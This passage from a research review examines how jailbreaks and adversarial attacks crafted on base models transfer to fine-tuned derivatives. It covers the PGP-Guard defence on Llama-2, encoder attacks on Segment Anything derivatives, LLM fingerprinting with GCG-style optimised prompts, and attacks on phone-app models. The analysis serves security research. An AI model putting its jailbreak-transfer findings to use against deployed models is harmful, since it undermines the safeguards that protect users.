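PGP's average TSR on derivatives of Llama-2-7B fell from 69.6% to 18.2%. Across the eight bases it fell from 75.9% to 26.1%.

Tan and colleagues attribute this to a change in how the protected model represents its inputs. But both changes cancel within each layer, so the hidden states passed between layers, which PGP uses, stay the same. If the transformation works as described, every prompt that jailbreaks the base also jailbreaks the protected model before fine-tuning, even if the attacker doesn't know a key exists. Fine-tuning must therefore have produced all of the protection.

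**Reordering** can't be the reason. Let P be the reordering and θ the base's weights, so that the protected model starts at Pθ. Because the two models compute the same function, the gradient for each weight is the same as before, just in a new position. A training step with learning rate η and gradient g gives

Pθ − ηPg = P(θ − ηg)

which is the ordinary derivative after one step, reordered. The same is true of every later step, and of Adam, which treats each weight separately. With the same data in the same order, the two derivatives would give the same answers to every prompt, apart from rounding errors and any randomness in training.

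**Rescaling** weights can leave a model's function unchanged but alter how later training changes it. For example, if a layer multiplies its input by a and then by b, both equal to 1, changing them to 10 and 0.1 leaves the product at 1. If Adam then raises each weight by 0.001, the original product becomes 1.001 × 1.001, or about 1.002, while the rescaled one becomes 10.001 × 0.101, or about 1.010, which is about five times the change. With other starting values, rescaling can slow the change down instead. In a large model, random rescaling factors would speed up some parts of training and slow down others, so the derivative could end up with a different function from the one ordinary fine-tuning would have produced.

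The defence mostly affected how the model responded to jailbreaks. On Llama-2-7B, the loss on ordinary test data was nearly the same with and without the defence, and accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems was 29.3% with it and 28.3% without. On two programming datasets, the share of answers with valid syntax fell by three to four percentage points.

Faster training alone seems an unlikely explanation, since TSR was largely stable across the learning rates Tan and colleagues tried on this base. Rescaling would need to have a stronger effect than those learning rates, or to favour changes that matter for jailbreaks. Rounding errors are also unlikely to explain much, since even 4-bit weights barely lowered TSR.

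Another possibility is that the transformation did change the base's outputs. The formulas above leave out rotary position encoding, which Llama 2 and many similar models use to keep track of word order. This encoding rotates the numbers in each query and key in pairs, so the factors in A cancel only if both numbers in a pair have the same factor. The description of PGP-Guard includes no such restriction. If the factors within a pair differed, the protected model would not have matched the base even before fine-tuning.

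Tan and colleagues tested an attacker who guesses the key by applying a random one to the base, fine-tuning the result as a stand-in for the protected model, and crafting prompts with it. On three bases, the best of ten guesses gave an average TSR of 29.9%, compared with 25.3% for the ordinary attack on the same protected models. They take this as evidence that the defence is hard to bypass without the key. The same result would also be expected if the protected derivatives had become harder to jailbreak by any means, in which case keeping the key secret would hardly matter. Their evaluation includes no white-box attack to test this.

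That evaluation always applies reordering and rescaling together, so it doesn't isolate the cause. Fine-tuning one derivative after reordering alone and another after rescaling alone would separate their effects. Reordering alone should leave TSR at about 70% on Llama-2-7B, and if it didn't, something other than the described transformation would be affecting TSR. Testing the base's prompts on the protected model before any fine-tuning, when they should all still work, and then at intervals during training would show when TSR falls. If it fell only as training went on, the developer could undo the key at each point and compare the delta with that of an ordinary derivative, to see whether the protected model had moved further from the base or in a different direction.

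## Tests on derivatives released by others

Researchers made most of the derivatives discussed so far for experiments, so the deltas may not resemble those in real products. Attacks on models that others trained and released for their own purposes are more realistic but harder to interpret, because these models differ in task, training data, amount of training and kind of delta all at once.

### Derivatives of the Segment Anything Model

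The Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023, outlines any object a user points to in an image. An image encoder turns the image into features, a small prompt encoder processes the user's clicks or boxes, and a small decoder draws the outline. Developers who adapt SAM to a new task usually fine-tune the image encoder and train the prompt encoder and decoder from scratch.

Xia and colleagues used only the public SAM to attack three such derivatives: one that outlines organs in CT scans, one that finds shadows, and one that finds camouflaged objects. The attacker has the image but knows nothing about the derivative's training data. Because the derivative's decoder is new, the attack is task-agnostic and targets the encoder's features.

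The paper's main theoretical result describes how the best direction for changing the pixels differs between the base and the derivative. Suppose layer i of the base's encoder computes a function fᵢ, and fine-tuning adds an unknown function hᵢ to it. Let Fᵢ and Hᵢ be the matrices that describe how the outputs of fᵢ and hᵢ respond to a small change in their input, and let g be the gradient of the attack's objective with respect to the final features. By the chain rule, the difference between the two gradients is

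g × [(Fₘ + Hₘ) … (F₁ + H₁) − Fₘ … F₁]

With two layers, the bracket is H₂F₁ + F₂H₁ + H₂H₁, so the other layer can amplify or shrink the effect of each change.

The result assumes that the two encoders have the same layers in the same order, and it uses the same g for both models. The formula feeds the derivative's intermediate values into the base's layers, but an attacker who runs the base from start to finish gets different values after the first changed layer, so the formula leaves out part of the real difference.

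The formula doesn't show that the deviation is large or that it makes attacks less effective, although Xia and colleagues conclude both. The formula holds for any hᵢ, large or small, so it doesn't predict whether a LoRA derivative will deviate less than a fully fine-tuned one. A large deviation can also leave gradient alignment unchanged, for example if fine-tuning only doubles the gradient.

To allow for the unknown Hᵢ, Xia and colleagues replace it with random noise in proportion to Fᵢ. After some simplification, the attack maximises

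‖dₘ + (ε₁d₁ + … + εₘ₋₁dₘ₋₁)/(m − 1)‖

where dᵢ is the difference between the attacked and clean features after layer i, and each ε is random noise. An ordinary feature attack would maximise only the size of dₘ, the difference at the end. The extra terms make the attack disturb the earlier layers too. This may be why it transfers better, whether or not the noise resembles a real fine-tuning update, since the output of an early layer depends on less of the delta.

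The attack also starts from a perturbation that was prepared on 20,000 ordinary photographs and disrupts SAM's features on most images. It then takes ten steps, and no pixel value may change by more than 10 on the 0 to 255 scale.

Without an attack, the derivative's outlines on the CT scans overlapped the correct ones by 81.9% on average. A standard attack, MI-FGSM, lowered this to 40.8%, and the full new attack lowered it to 5.2%. Adding only the noise terms to the standard attack gave 6.3%, while adding only the prepared starting point gave 37.5%. Nearly all of the improvement on this derivative therefore came from the noise terms. On the camouflage derivative, neither addition made much difference because the standard attack was already very effective.

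The same developers built the shadow and camouflage derivatives, both by adding adapter modules to the largest SAM encoder and retraining the decoder. The standard attack moved the features of the shadow derivative much less than those of the base, but it was almost as effective on the camouflage derivative as on the base. The kind of delta can't explain this difference. Xia and colleagues point out that the camouflage images are ordinary photographs and that the task is close to SAM's original one. Adapting SAM to camouflage may therefore have changed its features less, but the paper doesn't report the size of either delta.

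### Whether the damage follows the kind of delta

In *SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025) attacked the same shadow and camouflage derivatives. They also attacked SAM-Road, which maps road networks from satellite images, and Grounded SAM, which outlines kinds of objects it was not specially trained on.

The attack looks for a region of altered images that disrupt the encoder, instead of a single image. It builds four sets of four altered images, adjusts them so that mixtures of the images in a set also disrupt the encoder, and spreads each set out to cover as much space as possible. The final image is a random mixture of the images in one set. The attack also pulls the image's features towards the average features of 40 of SAM's training images. This step seems to matter most. In one comparison on the shadow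 derivative, adding it raised the error rate from 6.0% to 11.5%.

The table shows results for all five models. The CT figures come from Xia and colleagues and the rest from Qin and colleagues. The "noise attack" is the full attack by Xia and colleagues, which Qin and colleagues also ran, and the "region attack" is the newer one. Scores are percentages, and lower scores mean more damage, except for shadows, where the score is the average error rate on shadow and non-shadow areas and guessing would give 50%.

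| Task | Change to the encoder | Score | No attack | Standard attack | Noise attack | Region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT scans | LoRA | Overlap | 81.9 | 40.8 | 5.2 | – |
| Shadows | Adapter modules | Error rate | 1.0 | 3.0 | 12.0 | 13.2 |
| Camouflage | Adapter modules | Structural similarity | 84.7 | 37.2 | 33.5 | 31.6 |
| Roads | Probably full fine-tuning | Recall | 67.9 | 34.1 | 23.0 | 20.0 |
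| Grounded SAM | Probably none | Average precision | 51.3 | 42.1 | 32.8 | 28.9 |

The last two entries under "Change to the encoder" are inferences. Qin and colleagues say that their models include original, adapter-tuned and fully fine-tuned encoders, but they don't say which model has which encoder. The shadow and camouflage derivatives use adapters, and Grounded SAM probably uses the original encoder, which would leave the road model as the fully fine-tuned one.

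If that is right, the fully fine-tuned road model unexpectedly lost a larger share of its score than Grounded SAM, whose encoder should respond to an attack exactly as the base's does. The road model lost half of its recall under the standard attack and 70% under the region attack, while Grounded SAM lost 18% and 44% of its precision. These losses aren't directly comparable, because recall and precision measure different things. Grounded SAM also normally uses a separate detector to find the objects before SAM outlines them, and the attack doesn't target that detector. The results therefore don't show that full fine-tuning makes a model more exposed. But the road model is a probable example of a fully fine-tuned derivative, built for a real task, that an attack on the base badly damaged.

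The error rate depends heavily on the choice of attack, which limits what these comparisons can show about the delta. On the same shadow derivative, the error rate was 3.0% under the standard attack and 13.2% under the region attack. In the earlier paper, combining the noise attack with a method called PGN raised it to 34.0%. A researcher who used only the standard attack might have concluded that the adapters protected this derivative quite well.

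Qin and colleagues also tried an older attack aimed at the whole of SAM, including its decoder. It did much less damage than the standard attack on the encoder, leaving the road model with 47.1% recall instead of 34.1%. Replacing the decoder could weaken such an attack, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the older attack was also the weaker one on Grounded SAM, which probably keeps SAM's decoder. Qin and colleagues suggest that attacks on the whole model fit its details too closely to transfer well.

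Both papers lack two of the usual controls, a white-box attack on each derivative and an attack from an unrelated base. Xia and colleagues did test transfer between SAM's three sizes, which share no weights. Standard attacks crafted on the two smaller versions left the largest with overlap scores of 25% and 35%, compared with 6.5% for an attack crafted on the largest itself. The paper doesn't report the largest version's score without an attack, so we can't tell how much the attacks lowered it. Still, some of the transfer to derivatives could come from similar training rather than shared weights.

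### Language models and prompts that reveal their base

For language models, the best tests on released derivatives come from work on fingerprinting. The publisher of a base model may want to know whether someone else's private service runs on a derivative of it. One way to find out is to craft prompts that produce strange answers on the base and see whether they do the same on the service. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes several such methods. A fingerprint is useful only if it works on derivatives and fails on unrelated models, so these studies measure both.

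In *ProFLingo*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) crafted prompts that make Llama-2-7B give a chosen wrong answer to a simple question, such as where the sun rises. They put a 32-token string before each of 50 questions and optimised it on the base model. They then tried the prompts on eight popular models already known to be derived from Llama-2-7B.

The prompts worked on the base 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the chat format. On the derivatives, they worked about 40% of the time on average, ranging from 18% for Meta's own chat version to 58% for Vicuna-7B, with six others between 36% and 46%. On eight unrelated models the rate never exceeded 4%, so nearly all the successes on derivatives depended on something they shared with the base. Prompts crafted on another base, Mistral-7B, worked 24% of the time on average on eight of its derivatives and at most 4% of the time on unrelated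 models.

Jin and colleagues also crafted prompts with GCG. These worked on an average of 38% of questions across the Llama derivatives and at least 90% on the base, so about 40% of the working prompts survived. This is fairly close to the 46% survival rate for GCG jailbreaks on the derivatives that Tan and colleagues trained. The goals differ, but the similarity suggests that the deltas in Tan and colleagues' experiments weren't unrealistically small.

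The derivatives include models made with full fine-tuning, parameter-efficient methods and preference training. Jin and colleagues don't say which methods produced each model, so we can't sort their results by kind of fine-tuning. They suggest that Meta's chat version had the lowest rate because Meta could afford much more intensive fine-tuning. Among the Mistral derivatives, the publisher's own version also had the lowest rate, at 14%. This fits their explanation, but the publishers' training probably differed from the others' in content as well as amount.

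Vicuna's high rate may also be due to its chat template, the fixed text that a chat service wraps around each question before passing it to the model. Jin and colleagues crafted their prompts inside two templates, one of them adapted from FastChat, the software project behind Vicuna, so the attack probably matched Vicuna's format better than the others'. Prompts they crafted with a third method, ARCA, using only the FastChat-based template, worked on the base 94% of the time in that template but only 54% to 70% of the time in five others, even though the weights were the same. When a prompt fails on a released derivative, the cause may therefore be a new template rather than the delta.

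Prompts crafted on version 0.1 of Mistral-7B worked 70% of the time on version 0.2, more often than on any of the eight derivatives. Jin and colleagues say that version 0.2 is not a fine-tune of version 0.1, and they attribute the high rate to similarities in structure, data or training. If they are right, attacks can transfer more often between two models with similar training than from a base model to its derivative, which complicates the link between transfer and shared weights.

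#### A transfer curve from a single training run

Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B themselves and tested the same prompts repeatedly during training. They trained on 240,000 examples using QLoRA, a version of LoRA that stores the frozen base at lower precision. They adapted as many layers as possible and chose a fairly high learning rate, 0.0002, to change the model a lot.

The attack success rate fell from 96% to 62° after only 800 training examples. The decline slowed after about 40,000 examples, and the lowest rate was 24%, below the rate for all seven Llama derivatives from outside developers. With enough training, a parameter-efficient update can therefore remove most of the transfer, even if none of the training is aimed at the attack.

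This fall is much steeper than the nearly flat results Tan and colleagues found for jailbreaks. The starting models may explain part of the difference. Tan and colleagues began with chat models, whereas the plain Llama-2-7B had no chat training, so the first few hundred examples probably changed how it answers questions. A model that has just learned to answer questions properly may also be harder to trick into a wrong answer with any attack, but the experiment didn't include a white-box attack to test this. The curve comes from one run with 50 questions, and the researchers scored it by checking for a keyword in the first sentence. They didn't measure how far the weights moved, so the curve shows how transfer changed with the amount of training but not with distance from the base model.

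#### A larger sample

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested far more derivatives. They chose five bases with 135 million to 8 billion weights and collected 463 further-trained versions from Hugging Face, favouring the most downloaded. For each base, they optimised about 300 prompts, each of which makes the base slightly more likely to begin its answer with one randomly chosen token than with another. They classify a model as a derivative of that base if the same token is also the likelier of the two for enough of the prompts.

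When the researchers could see token probabilities, this method identified 90% to 97% of each base's derivatives and almost never mistook another model for one. A derivative can lose most of the base's preferences and still be identified, so these percentages are not transfer rates. Suppose unrelated models agree with the base on half of the 300 prompts by chance. A derivative that agreed on 60% would be more than three standard deviations above that, but it would have kept only a fifth of the preferences if it chose at random on the rest.

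The result shows that the great majority of popular derivatives keep some trace of the base's responses to optimised prompts, whatever their developers did to them. This is more surprising because the prompts are designed to work by only a small margin, which should make them easy to disrupt. The derivatives that the method missed had usually become much worse at general tasks. Those of Mistral-7B, for example, scored about 20% lower than their base on standard tests. This suggests that ordinary fine-tuning rarely removes every trace unless it also damages the model.

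However, a targeted update can remove the trace. When Hu, Jiang and colleagues gave an evader the prompts and token pairs, the evader escaped detection completely by using LoRA training to reverse the preferences.

### Models inside phone apps

Some apps store a fine-tuned model on the phone, where anyone who unpacks the app can read it. These derivatives show how ordinary developers adapt a base model. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, extracted 267 models from 62,822 Android apps. After setting aside 182 identical copies of Google's standard models, they found that 43 of the remaining 85 had nearly the same structure as a public model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's collection of pretrained models.

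They attacked ten of these derivatives, all based on versions of MobileNet, a small image classifier. They identified each base by comparing layers and measured

similarity = longest unbroken run of identical layers ÷ all layers compared

For each derivative, the researchers altered ten images from the internet using eleven standard attacks on its base model. As a control, they repeated the attacks on a randomly chosen public model. The altered images fooled the derivatives 23% of the time when the attacks used the derivative's own base and 7% when they used a random model.

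Success with the right base rose with similarity (correlation 0.93). Success with a random base also rose with similarity, which weakens the evidence that leaving more layers unchanged leaves a model more exposed. The two most similar models, which recognise Pokémon and skin cancers, failed on about 20% and 30% of the random-base images almost regardless of the attack, probably because they misclassified those images even before they were attacked. Subtracting each model's random-base rate reduces the correlation to 0.76.

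After this subtraction, four models have almost the same excess failure rate, between 25 and 26 points, although their similarities to the base are 48%, 81%, 97% and 98%. The model with 48% similarity sorts images into the categories of ImageNet, the dataset normally used to pretrain MobileNet. This fits the SAM results, where attacks transferred best when the derivative's task was close to the base's. With ten models and ten images each, though, the pattern could easily be chance.

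A follow-up by two of the same researchers reports a much higher success rate, but it uses a different measure and a better-informed attacker. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) found 53 apps with fine-tuned models, and their attack worked in 38 of them. The resulting 72% is a share of apps, not images. They read each app's model to learn which layers its developer had changed, then fine-tuned the base in the same way to make a stand-in that separates one class from another. An attacker facing a private derivative couldn't copy the fine-tuning so closely.

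The researchers measured how much the stand-in helped on derivatives they had trained themselves, using 50 images per test. Attacks crafted on the base alone succeeded only 4% to 34% of the time, even though most of these derivatives had a frozen base and a new head. These attacks targeted the base's original classes instead of its features, which probably explains the poor results. On traffic signs, the stand-in raised success from 34% to 72%. On flowers, attacks using the stand-in succeeded 36% of the time when only the head was new, and 50% to 58% of the time when the developer had also retrained 10 to 60 of the base's layers. Retraining more layers therefore gave no protection against an attacker who could retrain the same layers.
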